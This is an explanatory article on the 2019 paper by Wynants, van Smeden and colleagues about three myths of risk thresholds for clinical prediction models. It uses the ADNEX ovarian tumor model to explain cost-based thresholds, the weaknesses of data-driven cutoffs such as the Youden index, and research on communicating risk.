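# Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models: the 2019 paper by Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues

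## The paper, its example and the terms it uses

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns a patient's characteristics, such as age, a blood value or the findings of a scan, into an estimated risk between 0 and 1. Diagnostic models estimate the risk that the patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the risk that the patient will develop one. Developers traditionally built these models with regression, a statistical technique for relating an outcome to several characteristics, and they increasingly use machine learning. Doctors commonly decide what to do about the predicted risk by using a risk threshold, and intervene if the risk is at or above it. Intervening can mean operating, prescribing a drug, ordering another test or referring the patient to a specialist.

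In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) objected to the way researchers choose these thresholds. BMC Medicine published the seven-page paper on October 25, 2019, under the label "Opinion". The six authors argue from decision theory and earlier literature, and illustrate their points with data from a single model for ovarian tumors. They published the data and annotated computer code, so anyone can recompute the figures.

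Laure Wynants, of KU Leuven and Maastricht University, is the first and corresponding author. Wynants and Ben Van Calster had the original idea, and Wynants analyzed the data and wrote the first draft. Maarten van Smeden, the second author, was then at Leiden University Medical Center. Van Smeden, Ewout Steyerberg and David McLernon contributed to the idea. Dirk Timmerman, of the obstetrics and gynecology department in Leuven, acquired the data. They wrote on behalf of the STRATOS Initiative's topic group that produces guidance on diagnostic tests and prediction models. STRATOS (STRengthening Analytical Thinking for Observational Studies) is a large collaboration of experts in biostatistics.

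The article has three parts, each with a belief and a one-line reply in its heading:

- "Risk groups are more useful than continuous risk predictions." No, they reply: continuous predictions "allow for more refined decision-making at an individual level".
- "Your statistician can calculate the optimal threshold directly from the data." No, they reply: where a sensible threshold lies depends on the clinical situation in which doctors will use it.
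- "The threshold is part of the model." No, they reply: researchers can validate one and the same model at several thresholds.

A continuous prediction here is the predicted risk itself, such as 23%. A risk group is the label, "high risk" or "low risk", that a patient gets after someone compares that number with a threshold. Validating a model means checking its predictions against what patients turned out to have, preferably in patients whose data weren't used to build it.

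The three replies stem from a complaint about published research. Wynants and colleagues write that researchers often set thresholds ad hoc, by picking whichever value optimizes a statistical criterion in the dataset at hand, such as the number of correct classifications or the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (both terms are defined below). The resulting threshold may make no sense in the clinic, and a second sample from the same population would probably yield a different one. They cite five published examples of ad hoc thresholds, including models for complications after pancreatic surgery and for advanced liver cancer. They also object to papers that report a model's sensitivity without naming the threshold. They do not estimate how common either practice is, so the complaint rests on examples and their experience of the field.

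### The ADNEX model

The running example is ADNEX (Assessment of Different NEoplasias in the adneXa). The adnexa are the ovaries, the fallopian tubes and the tissue around them. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues built the model with the International Ovarian Tumour Analysis group, using data on women at 24 ultrasound centers in 10 countries, and presented it in *Evaluating the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery using the ADNEX model* (2014). They developed it on 3,506 women, tested it on 2,403 women recruited later, and then re-estimated it on all 5,909.

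ADNEX needs nine pieces of information. Three are clinical: the woman's age, the level of the tumor marker CA-125 in her blood, and whether she is at an oncology center. The other six come from an ultrasound scan:

- the largest diameter of the mass;
- the proportion of it that is solid tissue;
- whether it has more than ten locules (compartments);
- the number of papillary projections (small growths from the wall of a cyst into its cavity);
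- whether the mass casts acoustic shadows, which point toward a benign tumor;
- whether there is ascites, meaning fluid in the abdomen.

The model uses these to calculate the probabilities that the tumor is benign, borderline, a stage I cancer, a stage II–IV cancer, or a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere in the body. The five probabilities add up to 1, and the sum of the last four is the total risk of malignancy. Wynants and colleagues apply their thresholds to this total.

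The 2014 study includes an example patient, a 55-year-old woman at an oncology center with a CA-125 level of 42 units per milliliter. Her scan shows ascites and a mass 120 mm across, with more than ten locules, a solid part of 20 mm, no papillary projections and no acoustic shadows. ADNEX estimates her probability of a borderline tumor at 37.4%, of a metastasis at 11.0%, of a stage I cancer at 10.8% and of a stage II–IV cancer at 8.4%. Her total risk of malignancy is 67.6%.

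Her doctors use that figure differently depending on where she is treated. At an oncology center, they choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Elsewhere, they decide whether to refer her to an oncology center, which matters because women with ovarian cancer do better in specialized care, but general surgeons still treat many of them. Nearly every ADNEX figure below is based only on women who had surgery. The developers included only these women because a pathologist has to examine the removed tissue to establish the true diagnosis. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that the model might perform differently among women whose doctors prefer to wait and watch.

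ADNEX is a favorable example, because few prediction models have done so well for so long. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024), in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, collected 47 studies that tested it on new patients, with 17,007 tumors in all, and found that it separated benign from malignant tumors well across countries and settings. National guidelines in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden include ADNEX, but NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, found too little evidence to recommend routine use. If choosing a threshold is awkward for ADNEX, it is unlikely to be easier for a model that separates patients poorly.

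### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a clinic applies a threshold to a group of women and later learns which tumors were malignant. Women at or above the threshold are true positives if their tumor is malignant and false positives if it is benign. Women below the threshold are false negatives if their tumor is malignant and true negatives if it is benign.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, counted these outcomes for ADNEX in 894 women from a later study, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. The prevalence, the share of the group with the condition, was thus 49%. At a threshold of 10% there were 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives. Four common measures follow by division:

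- Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the threshold classifies as high risk: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of non-diseased patients whom it classifies as low risk: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of high-risk patients who have the disease: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- The negative predictive value is the share of low-risk patients who do not: 296 of 316, or 94%.

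Van Calster and colleagues consider the predictive values more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity and specificity. The predictive values are conditional on the classification, which the doctor knows when making the decision, rather than on the true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet.

Two further properties, calibration and discrimination, do not depend on a threshold. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risks. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 women to whom it gives a 30% risk have a malignant tumor. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the disease above those without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumor than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. An AUC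 of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect.

A model can discriminate well without being well calibrated. Among the 894 women, ADNEX had a very good AUC of 0.91, but its predicted risks added up to only about 353 malignant tumors when there were 434, so it underestimated risk in that group. In an extreme example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged because the ranking is the same. But the 55-year-old with a risk of 67.6% would then have a predicted risk below 1%, which is under any reasonable threshold for advanced surgery. Because a threshold is compared with the predicted risk itself, it is useful only if that risk is about right.

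### What moves when the threshold moves

In the dataset that Wynants and colleagues used, 41% of the women had a malignant tumor. The table gives their results for five thresholds. Its last two columns convert the rounded sensitivity and specificity into counts for 1,000 such women, 410 with a malignant tumor and 590 with a benign one.

| Risk threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | False negatives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 |
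|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 8 | 230 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 12 | 177 |
| 31% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 49 | 89 |
| 41% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 70 | 71 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 98 | 59 |

Three of these thresholds come from a rule. The 6% threshold reflects an estimate of the harms of each kind of error, 31% gives the fewest total errors in this dataset, and 41% is the prevalence. Specialists commonly recommend the 10% threshold for ADNEX.

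The model and the women are the same in every row. A woman with a predicted risk of 20% is high risk in the first two rows and low risk in the other three. As the threshold rises, women leave the high-risk group and none join it, so sensitivity cannot rise and specificity cannot fall. In a well-calibrated model, the positive predictive value rises because the women who leave have the lowest risks in the high-risk group. The negative predictive value falls because these women have the highest risks in the low-risk group they enter. ADNEX has a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.00 at a threshold of 0.1%, and a sensitivity of 0.00 and a specificity of 1.00 at 99.9%. This is why Wynants and colleagues insist that a model has no single sensitivity.

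In the table, raising the threshold from 6% to 10% spares 53 women with benign tumors an intervention but misses 4 more malignant tumors, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Raising it from 41% to 50% spares only 12 more women and misses another 28 malignant tumors. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the misclassification costs, which the table doesn't include. These costs are the harms of false positives and false negatives, including harm to health, the burden on the patient and sometimes financial costs.

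The head counts suggest that ADNEX underestimated the risk for women in the middle of the scale. The women who change groups when the threshold moves between 41% and 50% have predicted risks in that range, so if the model were well calibrated, somewhat under half of them would have a malignant tumor. Instead, 28 of 40 do, or 70%. This figure is approximate because of rounding, but rounding alone could not explain the gap.

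Predictive values depend on the prevalence as well as the threshold. In the data of the 2014 study by Van Calster and colleagues, 42% of the women at oncology centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 17% at other hospitals. If the sensitivity of 0.97 and specificity of 0.70 at the 10% threshold held at one of these other hospitals, 1,000 women there would include 165 true positives and 249 false positives. The positive predictive value would then be 40%, compared with 69% in the table. But sensitivity and specificity also vary between places. At the same threshold, they were 0.95 and 0.64 among the 894 women in the later study.

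### Related work by van Smeden and the group

Seven weeks after the article on thresholds, the journal published a companion piece by five of the same six authors. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers neglect calibration and that poorly calibrated models can do harm. Their best example compares two British models for the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million patients. The AUCs were nearly identical, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, doctors would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention using QRISK2-2011 and 206 using NICE Framingham.

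Van Smeden's later work covers similar themes. Utrecht University credits van Smeden and Wynants with leading the international team that examined the reliability of prediction models for COVID-19. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease* (van Smeden, Heinze and colleagues, 2022) gives clinicians twelve questions to ask about such models. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in December 2025, is the topic group's guidance on 32 performance measures. It is the final version of the 2024 manuscript with the 894 women, and it again uses ADNEX as the example. Its fourteen authors include all six from the 2019 article. UMC Utrecht now lists van Smeden as an associate professor and head of the methodology research program at its Julius Center.

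## Deciding whether a threshold is needed at all

A risk threshold is needed only if predicted risks have to be turned into groups. Wynants and colleagues' first myth is that risk groups are better than the predicted risks themselves. Groups are attractive because a doctor eventually has to act, and "high risk" is easier to act on than 23%. They object that a group label treats everyone who carries it as having the same risk, which discards information the model has produced.

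### What the label leaves out

Suppose a clinic uses ADNEX with a threshold of 41%. In the paper's data, 12% of the women labeled "low risk" at this threshold had a malignant tumor. A woman with a predicted risk of 2% and a woman with a predicted risk of 40% are both labeled "low risk". A woman at 42% is labeled "high risk" and may get a different treatment from the woman at 40%, although their predicted risks are almost equal.

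Subtracting the counts at neighboring thresholds shows who is in the low-risk group. The table gives the results for 1,000 women, about 590 of whom fall below 41%.

| Predicted risk | Women | With a malignant tumor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 368 | 8 | 2% |
| 6% to 10% | 57 | 4 | 7% |
| 10% to 20% | 75 | 16 | 21% |
| 20% to 31% | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| 31% to 41% | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Hardly any of these women had a risk near the average of 12%. Most had a risk near 2%, and a minority had a risk close to 50%. The counts come from rounded figures, so the last two shares could be off by several points or more. They are also higher than the predicted risks beside them, so ADNEX's underestimation apparently extends down to this range. Telling a woman that her risk was 35% would have understated it, but telling her it was low would have misled her more.

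A defender of groups can rightly reply that surgery is a yes-or-no decision, so the information has to be discarded at some point. The label would serve as well as the number if only one decision depended on the risk, the threshold suited every patient, and the model contained everything the doctor knew. But patients weigh the harms differently, and the same risk may guide two decisions that need different thresholds, since most doctors would order an MRI scan at a lower risk than they would operate. Doctors also know things that the model doesn't include. If a finding outside the model doubles the odds of malignancy, the woman at 40% moves to 57% and the woman at 2% moves to 4%. A doctor who knows only that both are "low risk" cannot tell these cases apart.

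### Cutting up the predictors

Wynants and colleagues distinguish this problem from "dichotomania", the habit of cutting continuous variables into two classes before the analysis, such as replacing a patient's age with "under 50" or "50 and over". They object more strongly to dichotomania, which they call a waste of information. When someone groups a model's output, the predicted risk still exists, and another hospital can apply a different threshold to it. When someone cuts age at 50 before the analysis, the formula treats patients of 50 and 80 as the same age, and nobody can recover the difference from the predicted risk.

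Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues also call dichotomizing a predictor a premature decision about risk groups. Someone who splits age at 50 has decided that this cutoff matters before seeing how age combines with the other predictors. A 45-year-old with fluid in the abdomen and a high CA-125 level may well be at greater risk than a 70-year-old with a simple cyst. They advise keeping predictors continuous and, if groups are needed, forming them from the predicted risk. ADNEX mostly follows this advice. It uses age as a number, but it records only whether a mass has more than ten locules, so it treats ten locules the same as one.

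### Where the paper prefers a number and where it accepts groups

The case for reporting a continuous risk is clearest in shared decisions, because patients who know their risk can set their own thresholds. Wynants and colleagues give the example of subfertile couples who want to know their chance of pregnancy. The available models discriminate only moderately between couples who will conceive and those who won't, but a calibrated probability is still valuable in counseling.

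The paper concludes that weak discrimination is a reason to keep the predicted risks rather than replace them with broad groups. If a model discriminates poorly, the predicted risks of people with and without the condition overlap heavily, so the "low risk" and "high risk" groups each contain many people with the condition and many without it. Suppose the average risk is 25% in the "low risk" group and 35% in the "high risk" group. The labels make the groups seem sharply different, while the percentages show that the difference is small.

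Wynants and colleagues accept risk groups tied to a recommended treatment in emergency medicine, where staff have little time to deliberate before they sort patients or act. Guidelines that recommend an intervention above some threshold are an intermediate case. For these, they suggest telling patients their own risk and comparing it with the guideline's threshold, so that the options can still be discussed.

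### Showing a risk or recommending an action

Whether to use a threshold also depends on what the software shows the doctor. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between assistive and directive formats. An assistive tool shows the predicted risk and leaves the decision to the doctor, so it requires no threshold. A directive tool recommends an action, with or without showing the risk, and requires at least one threshold because the recommendation has to change at some level of risk. The textbook *Improving Health Care with Clinical Prediction Models* (Smits, van Kuijk and Wynants, 2026) discusses this choice before it turns to choosing thresholds.

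Kappen and colleagues tried both formats with one model at University Medical Center Utrecht. The model predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery from characteristics such as age, sex and smoking, and its AUC there was 0.68. In the first study they randomized 79 anesthesiologists, who together treated over 12,000 patients. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on screen during the operation, without treatment advice. These doctors gave significantly more preventive drugs than their colleagues, but their patients did not have less nausea and vomiting.

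For the second study, the team added a treatment recommendation to the displayed risk and compared the periods before and after its introduction. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) reports the results for 1,483 patients. Anesthesiologists now gave patients at greater risk 0.5 more preventive drugs on average, and this time the odds of nausea and vomiting fell. The odds ratio was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83), which would lower a 50% risk to about 38%. Among high-risk patients, the odds ratio was 0.45.

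The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial of one format against the other. Of the 42 attending physicians in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first and received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more regardless of the format. Still, the doctors' accounts in interviews and a survey fit the finding. They said that using a probability alone took considerable effort, particularly where they usually decided by intuition and were busy with problems they considered more important. Kappen and colleagues add that probabilities alone may work well where doctors already think in probabilities.

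These results seem to conflict with part of the paper's case against the first myth. An AUC of 0.68 is modest, and weak discrimination is one of the situations in which Wynants and colleagues prefer a continuous risk to a crude classification. Yet the tool that used thresholds apparently helped patients more. The setting explains some of this. A patient under anesthetic cannot share in the decision, and the anesthesiologist has other things to watch, so the operating room resembles the emergency department more than the fertility clinic. The second tool also displayed the risk alongside its recommendation, so the doctors lost no information.

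### Fixed lines in practice

Besides saving effort, fixed risk groups can make decisions faster, more consistent and easier to audit. Two doctors who apply the same threshold to the same predicted risk reach the same decision. A hospital can search its records for patients above the threshold who did not get the intervention, but it would struggle to check whether doctors had followed an instruction to weigh the risk carefully.

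Treating patients consistently can harm them if the threshold is in the wrong place. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for this harm in hospital records. They reasoned that the danger from failing kidneys, for example, should rise smoothly as creatinine, a waste product, builds up in the blood. If mortality instead jumps or drops at a round number, doctors are probably treating patients differently on either side of it.

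Their data came from pneumonia patients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and from three successive sets of intensive care records at one Boston hospital, covering 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations. They fitted generalized additive models, which add up a separate risk curve for each characteristic, and built the curves from decision trees, which allow sudden jumps. They then tested whether the curve explained the deaths better with each possible jump than with a straight line in its place. They also tested for points where a rising risk turned downward.

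Several curves had such features:

- **Blood pressure.** In the pneumonia data, mortality risk rose abruptly once systolic pressure fell below 80 mmHg.
- **Creatinine.** In the newest Boston data, risk was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower among patients with worse values. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL.
- **Sodium.** Patients above 155 mEq/L had a lower mortality risk than patients at 145, which is the edge of the healthy range. Fluid and electrolyte replacement increased at about 150.
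- **Age.** Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 faded over the decades, but one at 80 remained.

Lengerich and colleagues infer that some patients just short of a treatment threshold would have benefited from the treatment given beyond it. That is plausible, but the records are observational, and some jumps in the risk curves may reflect sparse data. The study does not estimate how many deaths better thresholds would prevent. It also examines cutoffs on single laboratory values, which are closer to dichotomania than to a threshold on a model's predicted risk. In the team's simplified model, a threshold placed where treatment starts to do more good than harm produces no jump. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against badly placed round-number thresholds than against thresholds in general. Lengerich and colleagues do not want to abolish simple scores, which they value for quick and consistent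 assessment under pressure.

One of their findings shows that continuous risks can also mislead doctors. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of dying than other patients, and those with a history of chest pain had over 30% lower odds, probably because they received more aggressive care. A model trained on these records would predict a low risk for such patients, and a doctor who trusted it might withhold the care that had kept their risk low.

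Doctors and patients become gradually more likely to act as risk rises, rather than switching from inaction to action at a single point. Kammer and Maldonado, in *The Intervention Probability Curve*, model the chance of intervention as a continuous function of the probability of cancer, using a cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. They fitted it to data from two large American screening trials, one for lung cancer and one for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. The fit was close, with an R² above 0.97 in each case, and the fitted values agreed well with professional guidelines.

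If each patient and doctor had their own threshold, this should produce an S-shaped curve. For example, if these thresholds were normally distributed with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 16% of patients would have the intervention at a predicted risk of 30%, half at 40%, and 84% at 50%. But inconsistent decisions by doctors would produce the same curve, so we cannot tell from a good fit which explanation is right. Supporters of patient choice can welcome the spread, while those who favour fixed groups can see it as a problem to solve.

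### What patients make of numbers and labels

Words are a poor substitute for numbers when describing risk. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten randomized trials on the side effects of treatments and found that people overestimated the risk when they read verbal terms. People also disagree widely about what the terms mean. In the studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. Numbers can also be misjudged, as *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* points out. Experts regard a 3% risk of lung cancer within six years as high, but the public may consider anything below 20% low, so a smoker who sees only "3%" may decide that quitting isn't worthwhile.

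It is less clear whether the format of a probability changes what people do. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 466 findings from 161 articles. Many formats changed how large a risk seemed, but few had a well-supported effect on behavior or intentions. The evidence on whether patients prefer words or numbers was weak.

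*The impact of hypothetical PErsonalised Risk Information on informed choice* (Digby, O'Carroll and colleagues, 2020) reports a Scottish trial that compared numerical risks with risk categories. The trial asked people of screening age to imagine getting a bowel screening result and being offered a colonoscopy. One group read that their risk of cancer was 1 in 40, 1 in 1,600 or 1 in 3,500. Another read that it was "highest", "moderate" or "lowest", and a control group got the standard letter for a positive result. About 300 people returned the materials. The proportion making an informed choice, meaning one based on adequate knowledge and in line with their own attitudes, did not differ significantly between the groups. But at the middle risk level, agreement with a statement of intent to have the colonoscopy averaged 6.4 out of 7 for "moderate risk" and 5.4 for "1 in 1,600". Some participants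 said they did not understand what "moderate" meant.

The trial is a limited test of the first myth because the scenarios were imaginary, only 16% of those invited agreed to take part, and the numerical group also saw just three levels of risk. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that "1 in X" makes a risk seem larger than a percentage does, so using percentages might have widened the difference between the numerical and label groups.

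The Scottish program illustrates both sides of the argument. It offers a colonoscopy only to people whose stool sample contains at least 80 micrograms of hemoglobin per gram. About half of the bowel cancers in the screened population occur in people below that line, and most people who receive a negative result probably don't know this. But over half of the participants wanted a colonoscopy even at the lowest risk. Digby and colleagues calculated that letting everyone choose would raise the number of screening colonoscopies from about 14,000 to 400,000 a year, far more than the health service could perform, while finding few additional cancers. They suggest giving people at moderate or lowest risk information about their risk and advising them that a colonoscopy is not currently recommended.

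## Setting the threshold from the consequences of the decision

Wynants and colleagues reject the second myth, that a statistician can calculate the threshold for a decision from the data, because a dataset shows how many errors a threshold produces but not how much harm each error does.

### The risk at which acting and waiting cost the same

Suppose a woman's risk of a malignant tumor is p, and write C_TP, C_FP, C_FN and C_TN for the costs of a true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. If her doctor intervenes, the expected cost is

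p × C_TP + (1 − p) × C_FP.

If her doctor does not intervene, it is

p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_TN.

When p is low, intervening costs more, because she probably doesn't need the operation. When p is high, waiting costs more. The threshold t is the risk at which the two expected costs are equal. Equating them and collecting terms gives

t / (1 − t) = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FN − C_TP).

The top of the fraction on the right is the net harm of intervening on a woman without the disease, and the bottom is the net benefit of intervening on a woman who has it. Solving for t gives the formula in the paper:

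t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN).

The formula contains no prevalence, sensitivity or specificity. It does require a calibrated model.

This reasoning is much older than the 2019 paper. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold, treats without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests first in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. The formula above covers the simpler case where the only choice is whether to intervene.

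### Working it out for ADNEX

For ADNEX, Wynants and colleagues express each cost as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill:

- **False negative: 95.** The diagnosis comes late, and a general surgeon or gynecologist may treat the cancer instead of a specialist.
- **True positive: 15.** Some women die or become severely ill even though doctors found the cancer early, and surgery and chemotherapy do harm of their own.
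- **False positive: 5.** Removing a benign tumor can cause complications such as a blood clot in the lung or a bowel obstruction.
- **True negative: 0.** The woman has only had an ultrasound scan, which is very safe.

The benefit of a true positive is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80) = 5/85, or about 6%. At a risk of 2%, the expected cost is 5.2 with surgery and 1.9 without. At 20%, it is 7 with surgery and 19 without.

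Because 80 is 16 times 5, finding one cancer is worth 16 unneeded operations. This ratio describes women exactly at the threshold, where the risk is 5.9% and, of every 17 women, one has cancer and 16 do not. Most women above the threshold have much higher risks, so in the paper's data a 6% threshold would lead to only about 230 unneeded operations for 402 cancers found, or roughly 0.6 per cancer.

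The table changes one cost at a time.

| Change | Possible reason | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.9% |
| False positive from 5 to 10 | Unneeded operations delay treatment for others | 11.1% |
| False positive from 5 to 20 | The operation is much riskier | 20.0% |
| False negative from 95 to 55 | Missed tumors are less dangerous | 11.1% |
| True positive from 15 to 45 | Treatment works less well | 9.1% |
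| True negative from 0 to 1 | Leaving a benign mass in place does some harm | 4.8% |

The 95 is probably the most questionable of the four estimates. It applies to every malignant tumor, including borderline tumors, which are far less deadly than advanced cancer. But even if the benefit of a true positive were half as large, the threshold would be only 11%.

### The costs hidden in data-driven rules

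A researcher who picks a threshold by a statistical rule also decides how harmful each outcome is, usually without noticing. Minimizing misclassifications treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful and correct classifications as harmless. With those values, the formula gives a threshold of 50%. For ADNEX, that threshold would be justified only if an unnecessary operation killed or severely harmed 80 women in 100 rather than 5. In the ADNEX data, a threshold of 31% gives the fewest misclassifications because the model underestimated risk. About half of the women with predicted risks near 31% had a malignant tumor.

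The weights that the Youden index implies for false positives and false negatives are harder to see. William Youden wrote in the 1950 article that introduced the index that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable and does not depend on the relative sizes of the diseased and healthy groups. Smits (2010) proved in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that the errors count equally only when the prevalence is 50%.

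The proof takes a few lines. Let P be the prevalence, and let TP and TN be the proportions of the whole group who are true positives and true negatives. Sensitivity is TP/P and specificity is TN/(1 − P), so maximizing the Youden index means maximizing

TP/P + TN/(1 − P).

Multiplying by P × (1 − P) does not change which threshold comes out best, and it leaves

TP × (1 − P) + TN × P.

Minimizing expected costs also means maximizing a weighted sum of TP and TN, where the weights are the benefit of a true positive (C_FN − C_TP) and the net harm of a false positive (C_FP − C_TN). Maximizing the Youden index therefore sets the ratio of that benefit to that harm at (1 − P) to P. Putting this ratio into the formula gives t = P, so the index implies that the best threshold is the prevalence, as Van Calster and colleagues point out.

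Setting the threshold at the 41% prevalence in the ADNEX data implies that missing a cancer is only 1.4 times as bad as an unneeded operation, compared with 16 times in the paper's estimate. At a hospital where 17% of the tumors are malignant, the same rule implies that it is 4.9 times as bad, although a missed cancer does the same harm in both places. Smits gives the example of lung cancer, which is more common in men, but an oncologist testing for it would hardly judge a missed case differently in men and women for that reason.

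Smits objects to using the index by default but accepts it in some settings, such as screening. When a disease is rare, the index gives missed cases a heavy weight, which is reasonable if a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment. When a disease is common, it puts more weight on avoiding false positives, which can also be sensible if a positive result leads to an invasive procedure.

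Researchers still choose thresholds with the Youden index. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* recommends a threshold of 0.32 from this index as the "Balanced" strategy. The label is misleading because the balance between missed deteriorations and false alarms depends on how common deterioration was in the data.

### A threshold that does worse than no model

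Wynants and colleagues did not publish the expected cost of each threshold, but readers can calculate it from their costs, the 41% prevalence and their rounded sensitivities and specificities. At a 31% threshold, for example, 36.1% of all women are true positives, 4.9% are false negatives and 8.9% are false positives. The expected cost per woman is 0.361 × 15 + 0.049 × 95 + 0.089 × 5 = 10.5, so 10.5 of every 100 women would die or become severely ill.

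| Policy | Expected cost per woman |
|---|---|
| Operate at 6% or above (from the costs) | 8.0 |
| Operate at 10% or above (often recommended) | 8.0 |
| Operate on everyone | 9.1 |
| Operate at 31% or above (fewest misclassifications) | 10.5 |
| Operate at 41% or above (the prevalence) | 12.1 |
| Operate on no one | 39.0 |

ADNEX misclassifies the fewest women at a threshold of 31%, but a clinic using that threshold would do worse than one that operated on everyone. The 31% threshold spares many women an unneeded operation, but it misses 41 more cancers per 1,000 women than the 6% threshold, and each missed cancer counts as 16 times as harmful as an unneeded operation.

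Whether the 31% threshold does better than operating on everyone depends on the setting. The two would be about equal if unneeded operations harmed 8 women in 100 instead of 5. At a hospital with a prevalence of 17%, the 31% threshold would do better (4.8 against 6.7), provided sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The advantage of 6% over 31% is more robust, and in the paper's data it would last until unneeded operations harmed about 23 women in 100. The difference between 6% and 10% is too small to detect with rounded figures, so a clinic doesn't need exact estimates of harm to choose a good threshold.

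### Another sample, another threshold

Data-driven thresholds also depend on which patients happened to be in the dataset. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question form that gives a score from 0 to 27 rather than a predicted risk, but researchers choose its threshold in the same way. The standard threshold for suspecting major depression is 10.

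The team pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pool as a complete population. The Youden index in this population was highest at a threshold of 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 people). In each sample they picked the threshold with the highest Youden index, as researchers in a real study would.

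With 100 people per sample, the chosen thresholds ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave the correct answer of 8. With 1,000 people per sample, they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% of the samples gave 8. An error of one point may matter little, but only 45% of the 100-person samples and 79% of the 1,000-person samples gave a threshold within one point of 8.

Choosing the threshold from the sample also inflated the estimated sensitivity, on average by 6.4 percentage points with 100 people, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Specificity estimates were off by no more than 1 point on average. A sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression, so chance can easily raise the sensitivity at some threshold, and the rule favors thresholds where that happened. When the team fixed the threshold at 8 in advance, the average estimates were about right at every sample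 size.

Real studies are closer in size to the small samples. The median study in the pool had 194 participants, 28 of them with depression. Levis and colleagues also cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires. In 76% of these studies, researchers found a best threshold that differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, they recommended using their own.

A larger sample makes the threshold more stable, but it doesn't make the weighting of missed cases against false alarms more reasonable. At a prevalence of 10%, using the threshold of 8 implies that missing a case of depression is about nine times as bad as a false alarm, whatever the sample size.

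### When nobody knows the costs

Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data on costs are rare, and that estimates from one place or period may not apply in another. They suggest the simpler approach of asking how many false positives someone would tolerate to find one true positive. If the answer is N, the threshold is 1/(1 + N), so tolerating 16 false positives gives a threshold of about 6%, and tolerating 99 gives 1%. Asking for the highest and lowest sensible answers gives a range of thresholds, which is enough for testing a model. For severe illnesses, the top of the range is rarely above 50%, because most people consider a missed case worse than a false positive.

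Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. The clinicians were considering whether a woman who was already going to have surgery needed an advanced or a conservative operation. A doctor accepts 19 false positives per true positive at a threshold of 5%, 9 at the recommended 10%, and 1.5 at 40%. A false positive here means a bigger operation than necessary, so the range is not a direct check on the paper's 6%.

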